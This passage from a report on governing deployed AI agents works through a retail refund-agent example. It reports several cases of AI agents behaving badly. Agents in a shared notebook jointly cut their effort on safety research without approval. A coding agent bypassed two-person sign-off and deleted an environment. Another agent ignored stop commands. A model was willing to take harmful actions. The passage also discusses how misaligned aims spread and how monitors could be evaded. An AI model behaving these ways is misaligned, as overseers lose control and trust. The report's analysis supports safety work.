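If an employee notices the overpayments and deletes the record of the chipped mug, the summary and the workflow step remain. So do the records of every claim the agent has since paid under the new rule. The agent could learn the same rule again from those records, many of which have high ratings.

Agents can keep reproducing a malicious pattern after the skills they learned it from are deleted. In EVOMAL, which the survey describes, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library, and agents imitated them when writing new ones. The researchers then deleted the originals. By the fifth round, agents on Qwen3 were still writing and saving skills with the planted pattern in 68% of tasks, and agents on Gemma 4 in 29.4%. For agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, the rate returned to normal immediately. How far bad skills spread depends largely on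 whether each one leads, on average, to more than one new bad skill, as with faults that spread between agents.

Milder remedies have had partial success. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references rather than rules. Harmful completions fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. On the newer models, a similar reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but left its rate of unsafe answers in customer service at 100%, and it made two other models less safe in sales. A change in the model itself is harder to reverse because there is no memory entry to delete. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

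The surest remedy is to roll the agent back to a complete copy, covering all four stores, made before the fault. This works only if the retailer has kept such copies and knows when the fault began. Shao and colleagues could date the change in their refund simulation because they had full logs and a test every ten rounds. Rollback discards good lessons along with bad ones. Going back ten days would erase the refund agent's experience of 20,000 cases, most of them probably sound. It would not recover the refunds or correct any other agent that had copied the rule. Clearing the memory after every task avoids most of these difficulties, but the agent then learns nothing from its cases.

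It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to prove that an attack is possible, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the influence could become active again. If the refund agent handles the next chipped mug correctly, the retailer still can't be sure that it will handle other cases correctly. In their review of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing derived changes, or on whether repaired agents stay repaired once they resume learning.

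## How long do safety tests stay valid once an agent is in use?

If an agent completes a safety test without failing, the result puts an upper limit on its likely failure rate, provided that the agent and its work stay as they were during the test. In daily use, they rarely stay the same for long. Suppliers replace the agent's model, employees add tools and customers send new kinds of requests. An agent with a memory can also change with every case it saves. Even when nothing changes, a test without failures is compatible with a higher failure rate than it may appear to be.

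### What a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on n independent cases and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A test of 3,000 cases without a failure is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or two failures a day at 2,000 actions a day. To lower that bound to one failure a month, the retailer would need about 180,000 trials without a failure, equal to three months of the agent's work. A single failure among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or three failures a day.

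The assumption that trials are independent is hard to meet. Testers often run each scenario many times, but the repeats add no information if an agent that passes a scenario once always passes it. A test of 100 scenarios, each run 30 times, would then count as 100 trials instead of 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate would be about 3%, or 60 failures a day.

The test cases also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose 1% of customers' messages, or 20 a day, are of a kind that the test left out, such as claims written by customers' own AI agents. The test puts no limit on the failure rate for those messages, so the agent could get all 20 wrong. Including the two failures that the test allows among the other messages, the agent could fail on 22 messages a day.

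The formula has no term for time. If p stays the same, 3,000 clean trials are as informative after a year as on the first day. If something has changed p, those trials are evidence about an earlier version of the agent. They can still be a reason to think that a slightly different agent is probably similar, but the 0.1% bound no longer applies.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, relies partly on the record of earlier models. Those models had shown no signs of dangerous hidden goals while in use, so Anthropic judged that their successor probably had none either. It gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases had been.

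### Changes that should trigger a retest

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | How the retailer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | Failure rates can rise on some tasks even if the model improves overall | The supplier's notice |
| Someone adds a tool or a permission | The same mistake can do more damage, and planted text has new routes to an effect | The retailer's own records |
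| The agent accumulates memory | Past cases influence new decisions | Comparing the agent with an earlier copy |
| New users arrive | They send requests unlike those in the test | Sampling incoming messages |
| Another agent changes | The messages it sends may contain new kinds of error | Its owner's notice, or a change in its messages |

The retailer decides when to add a tool, but the other changes can happen without its decision, so a rule that staff must retest whenever they alter the agent would not cover them. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version of the model, the retailer can do so and at least test the next version before switching.

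Developers have a similar problem with their own tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that when Anthropic reviews a new model before using it internally, most or all of the evidence comes from versions of the model saved earlier in training.

A new harness is another reason to retest. After testing Mythos Preview partly on real internal work, Anthropic concluded that the remaining risk of unknown behaviour came from changes in how its staff used the model, such as heavy use of a new harness.

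A safety assessment can also be wrong from the start because a safeguard isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Claude and about 50,000 contractors giving feedback. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) traces the fault to a setting intended for internal tests, which turned off both the blocking and the log of what the filter would have caught. Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) during this period without assessing the contractors' conversations.

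Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. It still downgraded its February verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Retesting the model would not have revealed that the filters were off. Safeguards need regular tests of their own, for example with planted requests they should block.

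### How misaligned aims could spread during use

Most of these changes make an agent more likely to make mistakes. Use could also make an agent misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, May 2026) describes how misalignment could arise and spread after testing.

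Suppose a company runs many copies of one model. Almost all of them behave well, but in a rare situation one adopts an aim that nobody gave it. For example, an unusually ambitious task might lead it to seek resources or influence that the task doesn't need. Tests could easily miss this, because some situations arise only in real use, where an agent has more computing power and more ways to affect the world.

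The instance may then leave signs of its aim where other instances will read them, such as in a shared codebase or on the internet. It might do this on purpose, or other instances might just continue a pattern they find in their input. An ambitious long-term aim is especially likely to spread because it gives the instance a reason to enlist others, which an aim like finishing a spreadsheet does not.

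Mallen considers this the most plausible way, in the near future, for a model to become consistently misaligned and work against its developer. In deceptive alignment, the better-known worry, a model has such aims from the start and must hide them throughout its tests, which takes great skill. A model that acquires them after testing has nothing to hide during the tests, so the danger could appear in less capable models.

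Spread between sessions also weakens the 3/n bound. Starting every test session from a clean copy prevents this spread, but in real use each affected session may influence others. Let R be the average number of further sessions that each affected session influences, as in the earlier calculation for connected agents. If 3,000 trials pass without the aim appearing, the bound is 0.1%. But if R is 0.9, one appearance of the aim reaches ten sessions on average, so the bound becomes 1%. If R is above 1, the test no longer gives a useful bound.

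Mallen's example of spread is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. It shows that a strange trait can spread through public posts, but the trait was visible to anyone and didn't involve a long-term plan. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case because it spread through the agents' message board, but those agents seem to have been trying to do well on their assigned test.

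*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) reports that aims deliberately induced in one agent could pass to later agents through memory, and that removing the memory tool reduced this but did not end it. Overall, there is better evidence that an unwanted aim can spread than that a dangerous one will arise without anyone inducing it.

### Reasons to think the risk was low

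Mallen thought this outcome quite unlikely with the models of May 2026, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. In its April update, Anthropic gave similar reasons and added some about its own systems. Instances of Mythos Preview could communicate mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, which automated monitors or employees might read. If unusual material spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, someone would probably notice. A first attempt might also fail to spread but still alert staff.

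Wide spread makes discovery easier. If a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each affected session, it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one in 100. This calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but a monitor built on a similar model might miss the same sign every time. Detection can also come too late to prevent irreversible harm, and Anthropic limited its claim to attacks that take days and cause damage that people can repair.

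A safety case that depends on problems being discovered also has to show that someone will act on them. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board but did not act in time.

Mallen broadly agreed with Anthropic's low estimate but expected the main reason for it, the model's limited skill at planning and stealth, to stop applying soon. He was also sceptical of two arguments that a company might use instead. The first is that earlier deployments showed no spread of this kind, which is weak evidence about a more capable model. The second is that early attempts would be clumsy and easy to catch. But a misaligned instance might wait for a good opportunity before trying, which would leave few early failures to learn from.

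Mallen acknowledges an exception for an instance that cares only about its current task. It can't wait for a better opportunity, so it may be more willing to risk discovery. This kind of misalignment should give more warning than a patient long-term plan, and is closer to what was seen in the 2026 incidents.

### What companies report about spread

Mallen compared the safety documents of five companies and found an explicit discussion of spread only in Anthropic's. The system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control, though OpenAI's had more relevant evidence, such as on monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk overall but left out spread during use.

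Even Anthropic's discussion had little visible influence on its conclusions, since the later sections on overall risk did not mention it. Mallen suggested that Anthropic add the spread of misalignment between instances to its list of routes to serious harm. He also wanted its overall assessment to consider whether a model's motivations stay stable during use, instead of assuming that they do.

In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) still rated the alignment risk "very low". In August, the company raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic added that the evidence might still support "very low" and that the change mainly reflected greater uncertainty.

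Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but he doubts that the labels have strict definitions, so it is hard to say how much the change means. He also lists the eight routes to harm in the August report, two more than in April. The new routes are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Neither addition is the spread of misalignment between instances.

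*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* from August describes a mild case of behavior spreading between agents. Several Claude agents working on a safety research project shared a notebook. One became uneasy because the task resembled helping data get past safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and people found the note only after three days, when someone wondered why progress was slow.

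The agent's motive was arguably good, and Anthropic did not consider the episode a breach of its safeguards. But a decision that no person had approved spread through shared text and reduced the agents' effort on safety research. Anthropic can no longer argue that its agents have never spread unwanted behaviour to one another. People might also have taken much longer to discover the change if the agents hadn't openly written down their reason.

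Another limit of testing before release is that it can find a weakness without showing how serious it could become. Anthropic assessed the cybersecurity incidents and found two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Earlier tests had found both problems, but only in the milder forms described in previous system cards.

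Risk reports also go out of date quickly. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. In that time, the refund agent would take roughly 180,000 to 360,000 actions. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 before publishing it.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have had to decide how to treat software that changes after approval. In the United States, a device manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change. This requirement protects patients but discourages improvements to software that could learn from new data. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

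The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for devices with AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test them
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together

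Suppose a program marks possible tumours in images from two types of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program for a third type if it still finds 95% of the tumours in a set of images reserved for testing. If the retrained program fails, the manufacturer keeps using the old version. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use, so the plan couldn't allow the program to start choosing treatments.

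The FDA allows a plan to include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer must still describe these updates beforehand and explain how it will check them.

### Modification and learning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked applicants for jobs at the retailer would. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the act's requirements. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

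When a system continues to learn, changes to it don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The act also requires providers to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The refund agent that remembered mostly refunds had this kind of loop.

A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. An employer that buys a recruitment agent and adds its own tools may therefore need to repeat the assessment, even though it didn't build the model.

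These rules are hard to apply to changes that nobody planned. Such a change is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or purpose, but the provider may have to test the system to find out. If an agent rewrites its own procedures, the provider might not know there is a change to test. The act's separate duty to monitor systems after sale should help if the monitoring covers what the agent has learned as well as its results.

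Companies don't yet have to follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. Most of the rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

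Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Changes to an agent's memory involve no training, so they would never reach that threshold, even though such changes alone made SE-Agent much less safe.

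### Can a plan cover changes that nobody chose?

The American and European schemes both work best when someone can describe the change beforehand. An agent's memory in six months will depend on cases that haven't happened yet, so no plan can list its contents. A plan that permitted any change that improved customer ratings would be too vague to help, and would have let the refund agent become steadily more generous.

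The plan could instead specify what the agent's learning may affect. The retailer might let memories change the wording of replies or the order in which the agent consults documents. Software outside the agent would decide who can receive money and how much, whatever the agent had learned.

The retailer would also need a testing schedule. Testing the agent 3,000 times after each of 2,000 daily cases would take six million trials a day. More realistically, the retailer could collect a week's lessons, add them to a copy of the agent, test the copy 3,000 times and release it only if it passed. The agent would then change through a series of fixed versions, much like the updates in an FDA plan, and each lesson would reach customers with a delay of up to a week. The retailer would have to keep the test cases out of the agent's memory, since an agent that had stored the answers could pass without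 being any safer.

Some bad versions would still pass testing. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If every weekly version were that bad, two or three a year would pass. That may be acceptable for $80 refunds that the retailer can correct, so this kind of plan can work for common, reversible errors.

Weekly testing is much less suitable for rare and severe failures. If a misaligned aim appeared once in 100,000 sessions, a weekly test of 3,000 sessions would have about a 3% chance of revealing it. The test would also miss anything that spreads from one agent to another unless the retailer ran the agents together, and it couldn't show how other companies' agents would change. The plan should therefore not give an agent the power to take irreversible actions just because it has passed its weekly test.

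## Which controls suit which deployment?

A weekly test can keep many bad versions of an agent away from customers, but it can't stop a mistake that an approved version makes the next day. Other controls have to limit how many mistakes take effect, how much harm each one does and how long a fault lasts. Most ordinary controls lower only one or two terms of the loss formula, L = Σ [r(t) × s × n × c × k] + R, so the right choice depends on which terms are large in the deployment.

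### What each control reduces

| Control | Terms it lowers | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | s and c | A missing permission blocks an action whatever the model outputs, but someone has to judge which permissions the task needs |
| Spending and rate limits | n and c | Arithmetic, once someone has judged where to set the limit |
| Human approval | s | Tests with planted errors, in one of which people caught only 13.6% |
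| Separation between processes | k | Experiments on how errors spread in groups of agents |
| Monitoring | T | Incidents, including some in which staff noticed a fault and let it continue |
| Stopping and rollback | T and R | Tests of database backups, and incidents in which stopping failed |
| Memory resets | r | Experiments that compared agents with and without memories, though the interval between resets is a judgement |
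| Retesting after a change | r | The statistics of test samples, though which changes count is a judgement |

Reid and colleagues list most of these controls and many others. They don't prescribe any, because the same kind of failure can justify different controls in different deployments. They also rarely report a control's measured effect. For example, they rank structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other fixed fields instead of free text, among the most valuable technical investments, and cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination. That figure indicates how common these failures are, but not how many of them structured handoffs would prevent.

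The mechanism is at least plausible. In one example, a booking agent receives a free-text request that leaves out the departure airport. It assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong city. An empty "departure airport" field would have made it stop and ask.

Least privilege becomes harder to apply when agents delegate work. Suppose the refund agent can't make payments but can ask a payment agent to make them. Security engineers call the payment agent a "confused deputy" if it uses its permission on behalf of an agent that has no right to the action. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, has a simple rule for this. A delegated task may use only the permissions that both agents hold:

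allowed actions = P(requesting agent) ∩ P(acting agent)

Under this rule the payment agent would refuse, unless the retailer had explicitly authorised the refund agent to order payments up to some amount.

The software also has to check permissions each time the agent acts. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent authorized to spend up to $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

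Human approval can fail even with excellent reviewers if an agent can bypass them. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon assigned a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro, which inherited the engineer's elevated access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that this access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Testing how many errors reviewers catch would not have revealed this weakness, because no second person reviewed the change.

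Where changes reach reviewers, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors and comparing how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference shows how many errors they miss because of the workload. Reid and colleagues also want a maximum load for each reviewer, beyond which the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers.

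A spending limit is much better at stopping one large error than many small ones. Suppose five processes pay 7,000 refunds a day, averaging $80, for a total of $560,000, and the retailer caps daily payments at 10% above that. If the agent's error rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% of 10,000 requests, wrong refunds rise by $4,000 a day, which is less than 1% of the total and too little to reach the cap. But if the agent repeats a whole batch of payments worth $500,000 on an otherwise normal day, the cap stops it after $56,000. Once the cap is reached, genuine customers also have to wait for their refunds.

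Separating processes reduces the loss from each fault but doesn't necessarily lower the average loss. Suppose the retailer replaces its shared agent with five separate ones, each as likely to develop a fault as the shared agent was. A fault that would have cost $84,000 now costs $16,800, but there are five times as many faults on average, so the average loss is the same. Separation still lets four agents keep running while engineers repair the fifth, and staff may notice sooner if one agent's refund rate differs from the others'.

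The separation also has to cover every link between the agents. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Reid and colleagues point out that the error spread through the shared files even though the models came from different developers.

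An agent may not stop when told to. In a 2026 incident, an OpenClaw agent began deleting emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, and repeated stop commands from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Ending the program or revoking the agent's credentials works whatever the model outputs. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to test these measures in the system where the agent will run.

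### Three controls on the refund agent

In its worst version, the refund agent serves five processes and handles 10,000 requests a day, and its error rate doubles in the second week. It loses $84,000 in 14 days, of which $56,000 comes from the second week. Three controls would reduce the loss by different amounts:

- If staff detect and stop the fault after 7 days, the loss is $28,000, because the more expensive week never happens.
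- If weekly memory resets hold the error rate at 0.5%, the loss is $56,000.
- If reviewers catch 80% of errors throughout, the loss is $16,800.

Review leaves the smallest loss, but reviewers have to read 10,000 requests a day, which takes 83 hours at half a minute each. At $20 an hour, that adds about $23,300 over the fortnight and brings the total to $40,100. Earlier detection is cheaper overall, with a total of $36,000, if it takes one engineer, at $8,000 a fortnight, who samples the agent's decisions, investigates problems and can stop the agent.

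A small sample is enough for the engineer. Reading 200 random decisions a day takes 100 minutes. If they recognise 80% of the errors, they have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one in the first week, and on average they find between five and six. It is harder to decide whether five or six wrong refunds justify interrupting five processes.

How much review saves depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, the retailer would still lose about $72,600 to the agent's errors. With the reviewers' wages, the total would be $95,900, more than the retailer would lose by doing nothing.

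Resetting an agent's memory helps if its error rate rose because it learned a bad rule from past cases. In experiments, removing the memories brought agents close to their original behaviour. A reset doesn't help if errors rose because customers started sending new kinds of requests. An agent can also learn a bad rule between resets.

If staff stop the fault after a week, adding resets saves nothing more in this fortnight, because resets would only have prevented errors in the second week. Adding review to detection is more useful, because review removes 80% of the loss in the days before anyone stops the agent. Together, review and detection reduce the loss to $5,600, though the retailer has to pay for both.

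### When the best choice changes

The table shows the loss over 14 days plus the cost of each control, assuming that wages are the same as before, resets cost nothing, and the retailer pays its reviewers and engineer for all 14 days.

| Control | Five processes, error rate doubles | Five processes, constant rate | One process, error rate doubles | One process, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
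| None | $84,000 | $56,000 | $16,800 | $11,200 |
| Detection after 7 days | $36,000 | $36,000 | $13,600 | $13,600 |
| Weekly memory resets | $56,000 | $56,000 | $11,200 | $11,200 |
| Review that catches 80% | $40,100 | $34,500 | $8,000 | $6,900 |

If the agent serves only one process, review is the cheapest choice. Reviewers cost less when there are fewer requests, but the engineer costs the same for one process as for five. If the process has a constant error rate, hiring the engineer is worse than doing nothing.

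If the agent serves five processes but doesn't adapt, resets are useless and review is slightly cheaper than detection. Detection saves less than it would with an agent that adapts, because stopping the agent after a week prevents a second week with the usual number of errors rather than twice as many. If reviewers cost $22 an hour, detection would again be cheaper.

How often faults occur also matters, because the retailer has to pay its staff in good fortnights too. In the worst version, the engineer costs $8,000 every fortnight and saves $56,000 in each bad one, so employing the engineer pays for itself if more than one fortnight in seven is bad. Review pays for itself only if more than about one fortnight in three is bad. When faults are rare, the retailer should start with controls that need few staff, such as narrower permissions, spending caps and resets.

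This comparison doesn't work for irreversible harm. Detection after 7 days is worth $56,000 here because wrong refunds accumulate gradually. For irreversible actions, the retailer needs controls that work before the action takes effect, such as withholding the permission, requiring approval or having the software delay the action for a day.

Different deployments therefore call for different priorities:

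- An isolated agent that drafts decisions for one process mainly needs attentive reviewers, whom the retailer can test with planted errors.
- A connected agent needs narrow permissions and spending caps first. A delay before payments leave the company also gives staff time to cancel them.
- An agent on which many processes depend needs monitoring, a rehearsed way to stop it and enough trained people to take over its work.
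- An agent that adapts needs regular resets or a test of each new version, along with saved copies that engineers can restore.

The refund agent's worst version is connected, heavily embedded and adaptive, so it needs every set of controls except the first, which is a good reason not to build it. The retailer could instead keep the five processes and remove the memory. It would then not have to test new versions, but it would lose whatever the agent might have learned.

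### Is it enough to give an agent less autonomy?

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* is the best test of whether a manager can avoid much of this work by keeping a person involved at every step. It sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure and two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each contribution the system makes. At high autonomy, the system acts by itself between the points where a person delegates, approves or observes.

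All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, and 453 of the incidents (65%) involved low autonomy, so low autonomy doesn't prevent failure. The 65% figure doesn't show that low autonomy is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many people used each kind of system without an incident. The 12 categories were also developed from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, so it isn't surprising that those incidents cover all of them.

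The categories are also broad enough to hide large differences in harm. For example, the category for failures that nobody could properly repair includes a low-autonomy case in which Microsoft Copilot made false claims about a German journalist, which reappeared three days after they were removed. It also includes a high-autonomy Google coding agent that deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. A company that reduced its agent's autonomy might still have failures in this category, but less serious ones.

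The paper's counts give more detail when converted into shares of the incidents at each level. An incident can belong to more than one category.

| Failure | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 37.5% | 37.6% |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 1.3% | 22.3% |
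| People could not undo or remedy the harm | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Users came to depend on the agent | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences because the differences reflect which incidents became public. High-autonomy incidents also tend to be more recent and to involve more capable systems. Even so, the third row is expected, because there is usually time to prevent harm when a person has to act on a system's answer, whereas an agent may finish a deletion before anyone can respond. The first row suggests that keeping people involved does much less to stop a system from exceeding its instructions.

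Lower autonomy therefore helps with some failures, as in the drafting version of the refund agent, but it isn't enough. In many cases it may be better to reduce an agent's authority. The World Economic Forum defines autonomy as how far an agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal, and authority as what it has permission to do. In 2025 a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Without permission to buy anything, the agent could have searched just as freely and given him a list, and he wouldn't have needed to supervise every step of the search.

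### Who can stop an agent?

The calculations for the refund agent assume that the retailer can apply every control itself. Reid and colleagues explain when this is no longer true. They divide deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. An example is a company whose coding agents work only with each other.
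- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under shared rules, which they may agree among themselves or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace.
- In open environments, agents meet others with which they share no governing authority. Any common standards are voluntary.

A company can move to another tier without noticing. The retailer owns the refund agent and designed it for human customers, but a customer may have a personal agent write the complaint. The refund agent is then dealing with an agent the retailer doesn't govern, so governance is no longer singular, though it may still appear to be. This may count as federated governance if the customer has signed in and accepted enforceable terms, but if anyone can write in, it is an open environment.

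The power to stop an agent shows what changes from one tier to the next.

| Tier | What the retailer can stop | What it can't stop by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | All the agents, including any that its agents have started | Nothing, if shutdown works as intended |
| Federated governance | Its own agents | Other members' agents, which their owners or the shared platform may be able to suspend |
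| Open environment | Its own agents | Everyone else's, because no central body can enforce a shutdown |

Even under singular governance, if the refund agent has started helper agents to look up orders, they may keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that the main agent pass the shutdown signal on to its helpers. Each helper should also have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many can run at once.

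Suppose the refund agent operates under federated governance and orders replacement kettles from a supplier's agent. The retailer discovers a fault and switches off its own agent within a minute, but the orders still stand and the supplier may already have shipped the kettles. The retailer depends on what the members agreed beforehand, such as a cancellation period or a dispute procedure.

The shared platform can also use a circuit breaker, which slows or pauses activity when some measure passes a threshold. When agents share a limited resource, Reid and colleagues want the threshold kept secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below it. But then honest members can't predict when the platform will interrupt their business.

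In an open environment, the retailer can disconnect its own agent and refuse further messages, but it can't stop a stranger's agent from contacting other companies or repeating something it has learned. The retailer's most useful decisions come before any contact, when it can set rules for which agents its own may deal with, how much money may be at stake and what should make its agent withdraw.

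Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in this tier. A company can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few possible actions, or give it more freedom and rely on voluntary systems for checking other agents' identities and reputations. They consider those systems largely immature, so a narrow task is the better choice for the refund agent. The retailer would lose some flexibility, but the agent needs little of it because it mostly applies a written policy.

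T in the loss formula therefore depends on more people in each successive tier. A well-prepared retailer might cut its own stopping time to minutes but still wait days for a supplier to cancel orders. Rollback is limited in the same way, because the retailer can restore only its own records.

### Does official guidance take connectivity and adaptation into account?

Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Australian government, but it is a framework for analysis and sets no requirements. For single agents, they refer readers to other guidance, including the framework from Singapore's IMDA and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

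The World Economic Forum, a non-governmental body, has a voluntary playbook whose expectations vary with connectivity. Its three levels, which closely resemble the Australian tiers, are one organisation, several organisations on one platform, and several platforms with no central authority. The Forum also wants companies to record the scope of each MCP connection between an agent and its tools, and the conditions for revoking it. The Forum says IMDA's framework also distinguishes between deployment settings, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight.

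The two sets of levels differ slightly in the middle. If several companies ran agents on different platforms under a mutual agreement, Reid and colleagues would call this federated governance. The World Economic Forum would probably assign it to the highest level, because it has no central authority. A company that used only the playbook might then overlook a control it has, negotiating better terms with the other members.

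The playbook is less exact about what each level requires. It calls for stronger identity checks, authorisation and audit records at the highest level, but lets each organisation decide how strong they should be. It is based on working groups, workshops and interviews. Its stated benefits, such as faster deployment with lower risk, are intended outcomes. Its recommendations therefore reflect practitioners' judgement more than measurements of which controls work.

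The playbook gives more specific advice on adaptation. Before deployment, a company should record what the agent remembers between sessions, how long it keeps that information and how this memory affects its autonomy. The company should repeat its evaluations at set intervals and reauthorise the agent after an incident, signs of drift, or a change in its tools, authority, scope or context. An agent should gain more authority only when new evidence supports it.

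These rules would catch many of the changes that make an old safety test unreliable, but one of them is hard to apply to an agent with a memory. The playbook says that a person should review updates and that they should not take effect automatically. This rule seems meant for deliberate changes, such as a new model or a revised prompt. The refund agent in the earlier example saved a memory of 1,380 of its 2,000 daily cases. If every saved memory counted as an update, five processes would produce 6,900 updates a day, which would take more than 57 hours to review at half a minute each. The retailer could instead use that time to review most of the refunds themselves.

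## Will limits on deployment still work as agents become more capable?

The controls on the refund agent work only if the agent can't get past them and the retailer keeps them in place. More capable models threaten both conditions. A model that is better at finding flaws in software may find one in its own sandbox, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gives managers a reason to stop paying for review.

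### Why limit access rather than capability?

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's deployment context, affordances and permissions because nobody yet knows enough to set limits on capabilities. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, which smaller skills make up each one, or how much of each would be dangerous. For example, they disagree about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself to escape. But a retailer can decide that its refund agent doesn't need a command line even while that question remains open.

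Stix and colleagues expect limits on deployment to help now and in the near future, but they see two long-term weaknesses. Limits make an agent less useful, so the incentive to loosen them grows as agents improve. Much more advanced agents might also persuade people to give them more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

A more accurate model can give a company a financial incentive to remove human review. At $20 an hour, the reviewers in the drafting version of the refund agent cost about $4,670 a fortnight and, with an error rate of 0.5%, prevent $8,960 in wrong refunds. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the same reviewers prevent only $3,584, and the retailer saves money by letting the agent pay customers itself. The break-even error rate is about 0.26%. But these averages don't show the rare $500,000 error, which a reviewer might have caught.

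### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole. In a "state of vulnerability", an advanced AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, or could obtain that access by itself. By loss of control they mean events that do damage on a national scale or worse and are hard or impossible to contain, which excludes failures like the one at PocketOS. Their argument has five steps:

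1. AI capabilities keep improving, including those that could contribute to a loss of control.
2. Economic and strategic pressure leads people to give AI systems more access and more important work.
3. Some system therefore reaches the point where a single fault could cause a loss of control.
4. A fault eventually occurs, because nobody can rule out both misalignment and "pure malfunction", a failure that involves no unwanted aim.
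5. The fault leads to a loss of control unless safeguards contain it, and they have to succeed every time.

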